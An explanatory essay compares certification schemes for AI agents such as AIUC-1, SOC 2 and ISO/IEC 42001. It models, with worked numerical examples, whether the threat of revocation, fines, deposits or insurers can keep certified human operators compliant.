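# Certification schemes for AI agents and whether they keep operators compliant

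## What it means to certify an AI agent, and which schemes exist

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans how to reach it, and acts through software tools with little human supervision. Companies already use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, write code and review contracts. Certifying an agent means having an outside body check and confirm that the agent and the company behind it meet a published standard. Sellers of cloud software have gone through similar security checks for years. Certificates for agents are much newer. AIUC-1, a scheme written specifically for agents, dates from 2025.

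Six parties can take part in certifying an AI agent. The operator, which a buyer would call the provider, provides or runs the agent and applies for the certificate. The buyer is the business or person deciding whether to use the agent. An auditor gathers evidence on whether the operator meets the standard. A certifier issues the certificate and can later suspend it or revoke it (withdraw it before it expires). In some schemes one firm both audits and certifies. An accreditation body checks that auditors and certifiers are competent and independent. An insurer may also take part. It pays for some of the damage an agent causes, so it wants to know how well the operator runs the agent.

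Certification schemes exist because the buyer cannot see how careful the operator is. A buyer can watch a demonstration and read policy documents, but it can't easily find out whether the operator tests each update, or whether an attacker could talk the agent into handing over another customer's records. Much of this stays hidden after the purchase. A badly run agent can go months without an accident, and when one happens, the cause may be the model, the settings or bad luck.

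Suppose two operators each sell an agent that pays refunds to an online shop's customers. One spends $100,000 a year testing every update and capping the size of each refund, while the other spends nothing on such precautions. The shop would pay $500,000 a year for the careful operator's agent and $300,000 for the careless one's if it could tell them apart. It can't, so it offers $400,000 for either, and the careful operator ends up $100,000 a year worse off than its rival.

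If an insurer offers both operators the same policy against mistaken refunds for $50,000 a year, the careless operator, which expects $80,000 of such losses, will buy it, while the careful one, which expects $20,000, won't. This is adverse selection, where the worse risks are the most eager to join because quality is hidden. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss or cannot see the effort. It arises if the careful operator does buy the policy, perhaps because a customer insists, and then stops testing its updates because the insurer now pays for mistakes.

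A certificate helps if it is harder for a careless operator to get than for a careful one. Suppose passing the audit costs the careful operator $50,000, while the careless one would have to spend $250,000 on repairs and fees. A certified agent sells for $500,000 and an uncertified one for $300,000, so the certificate benefit, the extra amount an operator earns each year by being certified, is $200,000. Only the careful operator certifies. Economists call this outcome separation, and it makes the certificate informative. If the audit is so lax that anybody can pass for $50,000, both operators certify and the shop goes back to offering $400,000.

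The example ends on the day of the audit, and an operator can become less careful about compliance the day after. People disagree about what might prevent this. It could be the income that comes with the certificate, an insurer that charges more or refuses cover, or a legal duty with penalties.

### Declarations, reports and certificates

The cheapest form of assurance is the operator's own word, on a web page or in a completed security questionnaire. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a long paper on how to insure AI agents, warn that companies often answer insurers' questionnaires wrongly, sometimes through honest misunderstanding and sometimes on purpose. (Four of the paper's authors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, the start-up behind AIUC-1.)

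An attestation report gives buyers an independent professional's assessment of an operator. The familiar one in software is SOC 2. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets its criteria, and licensed independent accountants use them to assess a company's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* describes two types of report. For a Type 1 report the accountant examines the controls at a single moment, and for a Type 2 report, how they worked over a period of typically several months.

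SOC 2 gives the buyer a document containing the accountant's opinion, and the buyer has to judge what the findings mean. Strictly speaking, there is no SOC 2 certificate, though sales pages often refer to one. The AICPA is taking comments on a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

Certification adds a yes-or-no decision, which the certifier bases on the evidence, and the certifier can later withdraw certification. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body for certifiers, NABCB, requires the certifier to have a legally enforceable agreement with each client and to keep the authority to grant, refuse, renew and suspend certification itself. A yes or no is far easier for a buyer to use than a long report, but it leaves out most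 of the information the report would contain.

In July 2026, AIUC responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* distinguishes certification, which ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria, from what it calls deployment-specific assurance. This assurance is a judgement on whether the controls around a particular use of an agent are well designed and work. AIUC added that neither guarantees safety. Because AIUC sells certificates, acknowledging these limits goes against its interest, though it also sells the kind of expertise that the more demanding assurance would require.

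Schemes also differ in what the auditor examines. Some certify the operator's management system, which covers who is responsible for AI, how the company assesses risks, and what it does when something fails. Others test how the agent itself behaves. Trout and colleagues illustrate a similar contrast with cars, comparing a check that a car has brakes with a test of whether it stops within a certain distance. A management system audit is less direct than either, since it checks whether the manufacturer has a procedure for inspecting brakes.

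Reviewing a company's procedures and testing its agent catch different problems. A company with excellent procedures can still run a bad agent, and an agent can pass every test in March even if the company has no procedure for handling a switch to a new model in April.

### How an operator gets an AIUC-1 certificate

Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified operators, while outside firms do the auditing. Critics call AIUC's combination of roles a conflict of interest.

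Certification starts with the scope, meaning the particular agent, version, tools and data flows that the certificate will cover. The operator has a good deal of freedom in setting it. Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. A company with five agents could submit the least risky one. AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but for the Board's own glossary.

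In the same submission, AIUC listed what an assessment of an agent might have to cover: model versions, prompts, memory, connected tools, credentials and permissions, other agents it works with, points where a human must approve, and limits on spending and volume. AIUC wrote that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish that the configured system is under control. A buyer therefore learns little from "we certified the agent" until the operator says which of these items the certification covered.

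The scope also settles which requirements apply. The release of 15 July 2026 numbers 53 requirements, two of them retired, which leaves 51 in force:

- 8 on data and privacy
- 10 on security
- 12 on safety
- 4 on reliability
- 15 on accountability
- 2 on harm to society

Judging by AIUC's notes, at least five of the 51 are optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review and giving users a way to stop or redirect the agent while it works. I would have expected both to be compulsory for a system that acts with little supervision.

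Each requirement breaks down into controls. There were 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls according to a consultancy's AWS Marketplace listing from May 2026, but the July release may have changed those numbers. AIUC describes a single certificate with no tiers. Certificates can still differ a lot between holders, because each holder has its own scope and choice of optional requirements.

**Evidence.** The auditor then collects proof that the controls exist. For requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, the auditor would look for a configuration that restricts the refund agent to approved tools, a limit on the rate or value of transactions, and records of its tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so the operator can leave it out. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, stresses that the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, not only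 policies. Documentation counts for more under some requirements than others, though. The two requirements on societal harm (misuse for cyberattacks, and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm) have the operator "implement or document" guardrails, and Zeltser advises buyers to check what testing supports them.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against the standard, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios, based on real incidents, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. One common method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in an e-mail or document that the agent will read, so that the agent obeys the attacker. Six requirements deal with outside testing, covering resistance to attack, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact)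 and tool calls. In the refund case, a tool-call test would try to get the agent to pay out money it has no authority to pay.

AIUC reviews the auditor's material alongside its own results and issues the certificate. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a customer-service company that holds the certificate, reports that the process takes four to ten weeks and the certificate lasts twelve months. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an estimate of four to eight weeks. The tests recur at least every three months, and the auditor returns at the end of the year. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers who want newer information should ask for the latest quarterly results.

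AIUC also revises the standard itself every quarter, so two certificates issued nine months apart can be based on different versions. In the first quarter of 2026, it merged two requirements into others. The operator must define in advance which changes to the agent need formal approval. The standard's examples include a new model, a material change to the main prompt, adding or removing a guardrail, and a 10% shift in evaluation results. A member of the operator's own staff approves these changes.

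### Holders, auditors and cost

KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agentic platform, aIQ Capture, had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has reported more than 5,000 tests. AI Era's *AIUC-1* gives a figure of more than 2,000 for the automation company UiPath, but this source is an anonymous wiki and deserves less trust. KPMG also lists Fin, the legal-AI company Harvey, and the coding products Cursor and Lovable as certified. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, an accounting-software company, was certified in November and called itself the first agentic platform for financial operations to achieve this.

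A buyer can use these test counts to estimate an upper bound on an agent's failure rate by generously assuming that the agent passed all $n$ tests and that the tests were a random sample of the situations it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing every test is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of roughly $3/n$, which is about 0.33% for 900 tests and 0.06% for 5,000. An agent handling 100,000 conversations a month could therefore still fail in about 330 of them after passing 900 tests, or 60 after passing 5,000.

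The real tests don't satisfy either assumption very well. Testers pick adversarial scenarios because they are hard, so the scenarios are not a sample of ordinary use. KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests but not the number of failures. The bigger count may reflect a more thorough examination or just an agent with more functions to try, so I wouldn't rank certified agents by it.

Few firms can audit companies against AIUC-1. Schellman received authorisation in February 2026. Sensiba moved from provisional to full accreditation on 4 November, according to Sensiba (2026). The British standards company BSI offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC accredits these firms itself, whereas most older schemes leave accreditation to an outside body. Schellman, for example, audits against AIUC-1 on AIUC's authority, but certifies companies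 to the ISO standard on AI management under accreditation from ANAB, a separate American body.

Firm prices are hard to find. *AIUC-1, independent AI agent certification*, by The Trust Builders, a consultancy that prepares operators for the audit, splits the cost into the consultancy's retainer and the auditor's fee. Operators also have to count their engineers' time and the work of fixing any problems found in testing. The amount of fixing should differ most between careful and careless operators, so it matters more than the fee in separating the two.

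In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched an offering that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). An accountant's SOC 2 work covers the company's information systems in general, and AIUC-1 adds risks specific to the agent, such as prompt injection. AIUC also gains an association with a licensed profession. *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators*, in the Journal of Accountancy, argues that CPAs are suited to this kind of work because of their objectivity, independence and strict licensing regime.

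### The alternatives to AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems. Certification takes two audits. In the first, which typically lasts one or two days, the auditor reviews documents and meets the people in charge. In the second, usually 4 to 12 weeks later, the auditor tests whether the management system works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. If more than six months pass between the audits, the company may have to repeat the first. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, according to StartISO's training course *Maintaining Compliance*.

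A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. BSI presented it in 2025 as the first international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes how it covers the skills an audit team needs, independence, confidentiality and the audit process, and gives accreditation bodies criteria for assessing certifiers. The auditing firm is normally also the certifier under this arrangement, and an outside body oversees it. AIUC-1 separates the auditor from the certifier, but the certifier accredits the auditor.

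The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also dates from 2023. It is voluntary guidance and offers no certificate. STAR for AI, which the Cloud Security Alliance introduced in 2025, leads to a certificate. It is based on a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix, whose version 1.1 has 18 domains, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*. It emphasizes cybersecurity across the AI supply chain, particularly in the cloud.

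The table below follows the comparison by Trout and colleagues.

| Scheme | Issuer | Revision cycle | Certifiable? | Must a test score be reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Several years, probably five | Yes | No; testing required, no benchmark set |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US government agency | Several years | No | No; testing recommended |
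| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | Yes | No; testing required, no benchmark set |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Yes, in quarterly evaluations |

In a comparison of four schemes by Trout and colleagues, AIUC-1 is the only one with a required score. AIUC employs the lead author, which they disclose. They say they applied the same criteria to all four schemes and worked from the published texts, and that the other co-authors checked the section for fairness without endorsing AIUC-1. They also acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standards and "something of a moving target". The comparison seems broadly fair, but its last column deserves a closer look, starting with hallucinations.

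Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the shop takes back any purchase within a year, when it has no such policy. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations. Its nearest control, a general one on verification and validation, requires the company to define and document how it checks its AI systems. An auditor could confirm that the company has such a method and follows it, but a company with a weak method might well pass.

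STAR for AI has no control specifically for hallucinations either, though its general control on validating outputs would cover the invented policy. It leaves the company to decide how to prevent such errors and points to further reading. NIST's guidance on generative AI does address hallucinations, which it calls "confabulation", and recommends technical ways to measure and reduce them. The guidance is voluntary, so no auditor checks whether companies follow it.

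AIUC-1 requires the operator to have safeguards against hallucinated outputs (D001), have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months (D002), and keep a plan for hallucinations that cost customers substantial money (E003). An auditor would therefore have to treat the invented refund policy as a risk in its own right, which the other schemes don't require.

The text is looser than the table suggests. Trout and colleagues say D001 prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources, and citations that the user can see. But the version AIUC filed in July 2026 gives fact-checking tools and citations as examples of what an operator should do. AIUC keeps a more detailed list of evidence in its public registry, which may contain the firmer requirements. D002 specifies how often the tests take place and what records the operator must keep, but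 it sets no pass mark. The certificate therefore doesn't show how often an agent invents a policy, and a shop that wants to know would need the test report.

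## The case that the value of a certificate keeps operators compliant

After passing an audit, an operator could save money by dropping some of the work it did to pass. It could stop testing updates, for instance, or give the agent wider permissions than the auditor saw. According to one view, a valuable certificate is enough to prevent this. A certified operator can charge more, or win customers that would otherwise have turned it away, and it expects to keep doing so for years. If a later audit might expose the lapse, and the certifier would then revoke the certificate, the operator would be risking years of extra income to save one year's costs. Self-interest would therefore keep it compliant without an insurer or regulator having to step in.

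One can calculate whether the threat of losing a certificate is big enough to keep an operator compliant. Economists worked out most of the calculation decades ago, in papers about brand names and crime.

### Repeat custom as a guarantee

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. In the model, managers care only about money, and buyers can't judge the product before they pay. But buyers talk to each other, so if a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period and stop buying from it.

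Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing customers can fail completely to deter cheating. In a perfectly competitive market, the price of a good product just covers the cost of making it. An honest firm earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it gains more by cheating once and leaving the market. It stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the present value of its future profits exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. They described the extra price as "protection money" that buyers pay for good conduct.

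Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the extra has to be. The derivation is already in the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). A firm with a name for quality can keep selling the good product, which costs $c$ to make, at a price $p$, and earn $p-c$ in every period. Or it can sell a product of minimum quality, which costs only $c_0$, at the same price for one period and then leave the market. At an interest rate of $r$ per period, honesty pays if

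$$p \ge c + r\,(c - c_0)$$

If the good product costs 50 more to make than the bad one and the interest rate is 10%, its price has to exceed its cost by at least 5. If buyers discover the true quality only some of the time, Shapiro divides the interest rate by the chance that they do. With a one-in-five chance, the necessary premium rises from 5 to 25.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) describes the same trade-off between detection and loss. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If an offender is indifferent to risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged. Catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy for such offenders is to convict very rarely and impose very large fines. A certifier can't take this approach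 very far, because revocation takes away only what the certificate was worth.

An outside auditor can be worth paying for even when customers can punish a bad seller themselves. Saak (2016), in *The Value of Delegated Quality Control and Market Size*, compared a firm that inspects its own products with one that hires an independent monitor. A firm that skips the inspection saves the effort and can also sell its defective goods. A monitor has less to gain from skipping it, because its fee is the same either way and it saves only the effort. The firm can do without a monitor only if it trades often and its buyers get precise information after the purchase. Buyers of AI agents seldom get such information, which favours outside audits.

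The monitor also needs a reason to make an effort. In Saak's model, that reason is a continuing rent, a payment above the monitor's costs that it would lose if its client lost its customers. If audit fees fell to the cost of the work, the auditor would therefore have less incentive to do it properly.

### The compliance condition

With a certificate, an auditor detects the noncompliance that buyers would have to discover themselves in Klein and Leffler's model. Let $B$ be the certificate's benefit for one year, $K$ the year's fees and $C$ the yearly cost of staying compliant. A compliant operator is then better off by $B-K-C$ a year than without the certificate.

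Suppose it lapses for a year and saves $C$. An auditor turns up during the year with probability $a$ and, if there is a lapse, finds it with probability $d$ (the detection rate). The chance of discovery is therefore $ad$. On discovery the operator pays a fine $F$, if the scheme has one, and loses the certificate for good, starting next year. The operator gives next year's income a weight of $\delta$, the following year's $\delta^2$, and so on. With $\delta=0.9$, a dollar next year counts for 90 cents today. The lost income adds up to $\delta(B-K-C)/(1-\delta)$, so the operator complies when

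$$C \le a\,d\left[F + \frac{\delta\,(B-K-C)}{1-\delta}\right]$$

The left side is the saving from a lapse, and the right side is the expected loss. The same inequality applies to an operator that plans to lapse every year until someone notices, because it faces the same choice each year.

Suppose, for illustration, that $B=100$, $K=10$ and $C=30$, in thousands of dollars, with $d=0.5$, $\delta=0.9$ and no fine. The compliant operator earns a net 60 a year, and the future income it would lose if caught in a lapse is worth 540 today. An audit catches half of all lapses, so the expected loss is $270a$. This equals the saving of 30 when $a$ is about 0.11, so roughly one audit every nine years is enough to keep this operator compliant.

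This figure is low mainly because it assumes that revocation is permanent. If revocation lasts only one year, the operator loses 60 next year, which is worth 54 today. An annual audit that finds half of all lapses then produces an expected loss of 27, which is less than the 30 the operator saves by lapsing. Two independent audits a year would be enough, because together they would catch a lapse 75% of the time. Alternatively, the certifier could keep the annual audit and revoke for two years. If it audited only one year in four, it would have to revoke for six years.

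The result is just as sensitive to the certificate benefit, $B$. If few buyers reward the certificate and $B$ falls to 40, fees and compliance costs use up the whole benefit. The operator then loses nothing when the certifier revokes the certificate, so no audit rate can keep it compliant. Klein and Leffler's competitive firm is in the same position. The argument depends on buyers rewarding certificates, and whether they do is an empirical question.

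Without a fine, the condition rearranges to

$$B-K-C \ge \frac{r\,C}{a\,d}, \qquad r=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

which is Shapiro's premium, with an auditor's chance of discovery in place of the buyers'. In the example $r$ is about 11%, and with annual audits the certificate has to earn the operator at least 6.7 a year after all costs. The benefit $B$ must therefore be at least 46.7.

A higher compliance cost $C$ weakens the incentive to comply in two ways, because it raises what the operator saves by lapsing and reduces the income it would lose with its certificate. The careful refund-agent operator described earlier spends 100 a year on precautions and 50 on the audit, for a certificate worth 200. It therefore clears 50 a year, and losing that income would cost it 450 in today's terms. Keeping it compliant takes a 44% chance of audit, four times the figure in the main example, even though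 its certificate is worth twice as much.

$C$ includes only spending that the operator can still stop. If the operator has already built a system that tests each update automatically, switching it off saves little. Klein and Leffler made a similar point about machinery that a firm can't resell. Such machinery helps to guarantee quality because the firm would lose the investment along with its customers. A standard that requires durable controls is therefore easier to enforce than one that relies on staff repeating manual checks every month.

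### When the operator pays for each audit

So far extra audits have cost nothing. In practice the operator usually pays for them, and every dollar it spends on audits is a dollar less that it would lose through revocation. If each audit costs $A$, the expected fees become $K=10+aA$ and the operator's yearly gain falls to $60-aA$. The condition in the example is now

$$30 \le 4.5\,a\,(60-aA)$$

Raising the chance of an audit at first increases the loss an operator can expect from a lapse. Past a certain point, it mostly uses up the income from certification, so the operator has less to lose if its certificate is revoked.

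| Cost of an audit (thousands of dollars) | Lowest audit rate that works | Highest audit rate that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% a year | No upper limit |
| 50 | 12% a year | About 1.08 audits a year |
| 100 | 15% a year | 45% a year |
| 135 | 22% a year | 22% a year |
| Above 135 | None | None |

In this example, if an audit costs 100, auditing the operator about one year in five keeps it compliant. Auditing it every year doesn't, because the operator would pay 140 a year in fees and compliance costs for a certificate worth 100, and would do better to leave the scheme. Annual audits keep the operator compliant only if each one costs no more than about 53.

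AIUC-1 requires an audit every year, so its price matters a good deal to small operators. The same price would be a minor expense for a company whose certificate brings in a million dollars.

A cheaper audit helps, but one that finds more lapses can help more. If the auditor found every lapse instead of half of them, the highest workable cost would double to 270, because operators would face a greater threat from the same number of audits.

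Certifiers can also aim audits at the operators most likely to have lapsed. Suppose an audit costs 200, far above the limit in the table, but the certifier uses complaints and test results to choose its targets, so that it audits 30% of lapsed operators each year and 10% of compliant ones. A compliant operator then spends an average of 20 a year on audits and keeps 40, so its future income is worth 360. A lapsed operator faces a 15% chance of discovery and an expected loss of 54, well above the 30 it saves. The results of AIUC-1's quarterly tests could help certifiers choose which operators to audit.

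### Fines and deposits

A fine adds to the operator's loss from getting caught without reducing its income in the years when it complies. In the example, a fine of 6 closes the gap with annual audits and a one-year revocation. The fine has to be 60 if audits are annual but the certificate is worthless ($B=40$), and 660 if revocation is permanent but the chance of an audit is only 5%. A certifier can write modest penalties into its contract with the operator, but above some size it would probably need legal backing to collect them.

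A deposit removes the need to collect a fine, because the operator pays in advance and loses the money if caught breaking the rules. *AME* (2026), a proposal for crediting people who contribute to generative AI, simulates such a deposit. When the deposit was seven times the reward, honesty remained worthwhile with a probability above 99.9%, even though auditors checked only 10% of the time.

The effect of a deposit depends on who gets the interest. Suppose the operator in the main example deposits 60 and earns nothing on it. At 11%, it loses 6.7 a year in interest, which reduces the certificate's value to it from 60 a year to 53.3. The future income is then worth 480, and adding the deposit brings the total loss to 540, the same as without a deposit. If the operator keeps the interest, the total loss rises to 600. Klein and Leffler treated a firm's spending on its brand as a kind of collateral,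 on which the price premium pays a normal return, and the same logic explains why the deposit without interest adds nothing here. Such a deposit is still useful when revocation is short, because the operator loses the money for good even if it gets the certificate back. In the one-year case, it doubles the loss from 54 to 108.

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) derives a condition closely related to the compliance condition, for providers that put down a deposit and hold a reputation tier. The forfeited part of the deposit plus the discounted loss from failing an audit must at least equal the gain from cheating. Dropping an operator by a tier is a milder penalty than revoking its certificate. The framework allows for honest providers that fail an audit by mistake, so only the extra chance of failure that comes from cheating deters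 cheating.

Mistakes of this kind weaken the certificate by narrowing the gap between careful and careless operators and by making the future income of careful ones less certain. If a compliant operator in the main example fails 5% of its audits, and any failure means permanently losing its certificate, the necessary audit chance rises from 11% to 13%. The effect is small here because audits are rare. An operator audited every year would lose its certificate by mistake after twenty years on average, and it might reasonably ask for an appeal.

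### Comparison with recent models of auditing

Three papers from 2026 analyse auditing in more detail. Their results mostly support the simple condition but also show where it is too simple.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book that draws mainly on Indian law, use a one-period version of this argument. A company complies if the cost of compliance is below $\rho(F+L)$, where $\rho$ is the chance that a breach happens and the regulator detects and punishes it, $F$ is the fine and $L$ is the damage to the company's reputation. They set the cost at 100 million rupees, the fine at 2.5 billion and the reputational damage at 1 billion, so the company complies if $\rho$ exceeds 2.9%. They conclude that detection is the weak point, since the fines are already large. With a private certificate, there may be no fine, and $L$ is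 the future income from the certificate, which could be small, so the penalty is at least as likely as detection to be the weak point.

Their inspection game is more useful for working out what makes up the detection rate $d$. If an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those, the chance of catching a particular fault is $\tfrac{8}{20}\times 0.8$, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. Setting $d$ to 32% in the main example raises the necessary chance of an audit from 11% to 17%. The 69% applies only if the fault is still there in the third year, so an operator that cuts corners for a few months and then repairs the damage is much less likely to be caught.

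Darapaneni and colleagues recommend more accurate or better-targeted inspection over more auditors. Their formula alone doesn't support this, because examining 16 controls instead of 8 would raise detection to 64%, while finding every fault in the same 8 would raise it only to 40%. They base the recommendation on cost, since they expect automated checks to improve detection almost for free. That seems plausible for checking a configuration setting or a spending limit, but less so for judging whether a human approver actually reads what the agent proposes.

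Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a body that pays people according to what they claim about themselves and can audit some of the claims. The "agents" are people or firms, such as benefit applicants. In one example, a low type receives 1 for an honest claim and 2 for claiming to be a high type, with a penalty of 4 if the false claim is audited. Lying is therefore worth $2-4p$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of an audit, so every low type lies if $p$ is just below a quarter and none do if it is just above. The compliance condition has the same kind of threshold, so a certifier that sets its audit rate at exactly the calculated minimum could lose every operator's compliance through a small error in its estimate of $B$ or $d$.

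Das and colleagues also prove that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditing body worse off. As in Becker, the body can respond to a larger penalty by auditing less, without changing anyone's incentives. This agrees with the effect of fines in the certificate example. The result doesn't extend to more frequent audits, at least when the operator pays for them.

Das and colleagues show that when the audit budget is limited, one person's chance of being audited can depend on what others claim, which the simple condition ignores. Below a certain budget, everybody can claim the top type and get away with it often enough to make lying worthwhile, because the same few audits have to cover all the claims. In the example above, the threshold is one audit for every four people. Targeted auditing of AI operators could run into a similar problem. A certifier may be able to investigate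 five suspicious cases, but fifty at once might be too many because few firms are authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie, so the threshold would presumably be higher with imperfect audits.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat compliance as a matter of degree. Their operator has to remove people's data from a trained model on request and chooses how thoroughly to do so. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, and each further improvement reduces accuracy by more than the last. Larger fines lead to more thorough removal, but with diminishing effect, which Lin and colleagues call the "penalty saturation effect". In their simulations, most of the improvement comes before the fine reaches about twice the cost of a single inspection.

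That number means little outside the simulation, which Lin and colleagues calibrated on a 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits. The shape of the curve is more likely to carry over. They attribute it to the rising cost of compliance, and the last few improvements to an AI agent's safety are probably the most expensive too. Losing a certificate enters an operator's calculation as a fine does, so increases in $B$ should also have diminishing effects. Doubling $B$ might lead an operator to test most of its updates, but not all of them.

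### Auditors that decide whether to audit

The compliance condition assumes a fixed audit chance $a$. If the certifier can decide each year whether an audit is worthwhile, larger penalties may not increase compliance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives this for an AI system and its auditor, and connects it to an older result known as the paradox of penalties. A larger penalty lowers the rate of auditing, while the rate of compliance depends only on what the auditor stands to gain.

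Suppose an audit costs the certifier 50 and catching a lapse is worth 200 to it, perhaps because its reputation improves. If audits detect 50% of lapses, an audit is worthwhile only when at least half of the operators have lapsed. The lapse rate settles at one half, because the certifier stops auditing and more operators lapse when the rate is lower, and it audits more and some operators return to compliance when the rate is higher. Doubling the loss from revocation would cut the chance of an audit needed to deter lapses from 11% to under 6% in the main example, but half of the operators would still be in breach.

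The certifier can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate in advance, as it does under a standard with a mandatory annual audit. In Lin and colleagues' model, too, the auditor always does better overall by announcing how intensively it will inspect. But if it cares much more about its net revenue than about compliance, it announces less inspection than it would otherwise have carried out, and compliance gets worse. A fixed schedule also commits the certifier only to the audit rate $a$, so it can still reduce the thoroughness of each audit, $d$.

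### Impatience, leniency and new names

The operator in the main example expects to be in business indefinitely and values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Many AI companies are young, and some will close, sell the product or replace it within a few years. If an operator has a 20% chance of doing so each year, its effective $\delta$ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the chance of an audit needed to keep it compliant rises from 11% to 39%. An operator so short of cash that it values next year's income at half of this year's would need an audit every year.

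An operator that knows it will shut down in December has no future certificate income to lose. Klein and Leffler acknowledged that if everybody knows which period is a firm's last, no price premium can guarantee quality in that period, and the guarantee then fails in each earlier period too, starting with the one just before. Uncertainty about the date prevents this, though some buyers will still deal with a firm in its last period and get cheated.

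Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler noted that firms with growing demand need smaller premiums. If the operator's yearly gain of 60 grows by 5% a year, an audit chance of about 6% is enough. But rapid growth could also increase the temptation to cheat. In their model, a cheating firm expands its output because its costs are lower, and at an interest rate of 5% the guarantee can hold as long as output grows no more than twentyfold. Klein and Leffler thought this a safe assumption for most products, because production costs rise steeply as a firm expands. It looks less safe for software. An operator that skips human review, for example, could take on many customers before the next audit, and each one would add to its savings.

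Revocation also has to be credible. A certifier that revokes a certificate loses the fees and reveals that it certified a careless operator, so it may prefer a quiet warning. If it revokes in only one of every five cases that its auditors find, the necessary audit chance in the main example rises to 56%. Becker mentioned a similar difficulty with severe punishments, which judges and juries may be reluctant to impose. A certifier would be more willing to impose a short suspension, but permanent revocation costs the operator ten times as much as a one-year suspension. It therefore deters more even if the certifier revokes in only one case out of eight but would always impose the suspension.

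The weakest assumption for AI agents seems to be that an operator can't come back under a new name. Klein and Leffler assumed that firms couldn't do this. In Shapiro's model, newcomers have to sell good products at the price of bad ones until they have proved themselves, which makes starting over expensive. Without such a cost, a firm could cheat, leave and return indefinitely.

For an AI operator, starting again might mean registering a subsidiary, renaming the agent and applying for a new certificate. If that took ten weeks, as it can with AIUC-1, the wait would cost the operator in the main example about 12, and new fees would cost another 10. Even with an audit every year, the expected loss from a lapse would then be about 11, far below the 30 that the lapse saves. For annual audits to deter the lapse, a new start would have to cost at least 60. A certifier could raise the cost to that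 level by refusing applicants that share owners or an underlying system with an operator it has expelled, but rival certifiers would have to refuse them too.

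## The case for letting insurers enforce certification

Revoking a certificate is a weak threat if buyers pay little extra for certified agents, or if an expelled operator can return under a new name. Some people think insurers could supply the missing pressure. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money when the operator gets careless, so it has its own reason to check on the operator. Trout and colleagues make this argument and contrast insurers with the firms that sell AI audits and tests. Those firms have reputations to protect but little money at stake if an agent they approved later causes harm.

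### What an insurer can do about a careless operator

An insurer can start by refusing to cover an operator. Companies often need insurance to do business, so a refusal could hurt as much as losing a certificate, provided no other insurer offers cover. Changing its name might not help the operator either, because Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask who manages AI risk at the company and what that person's track record is.

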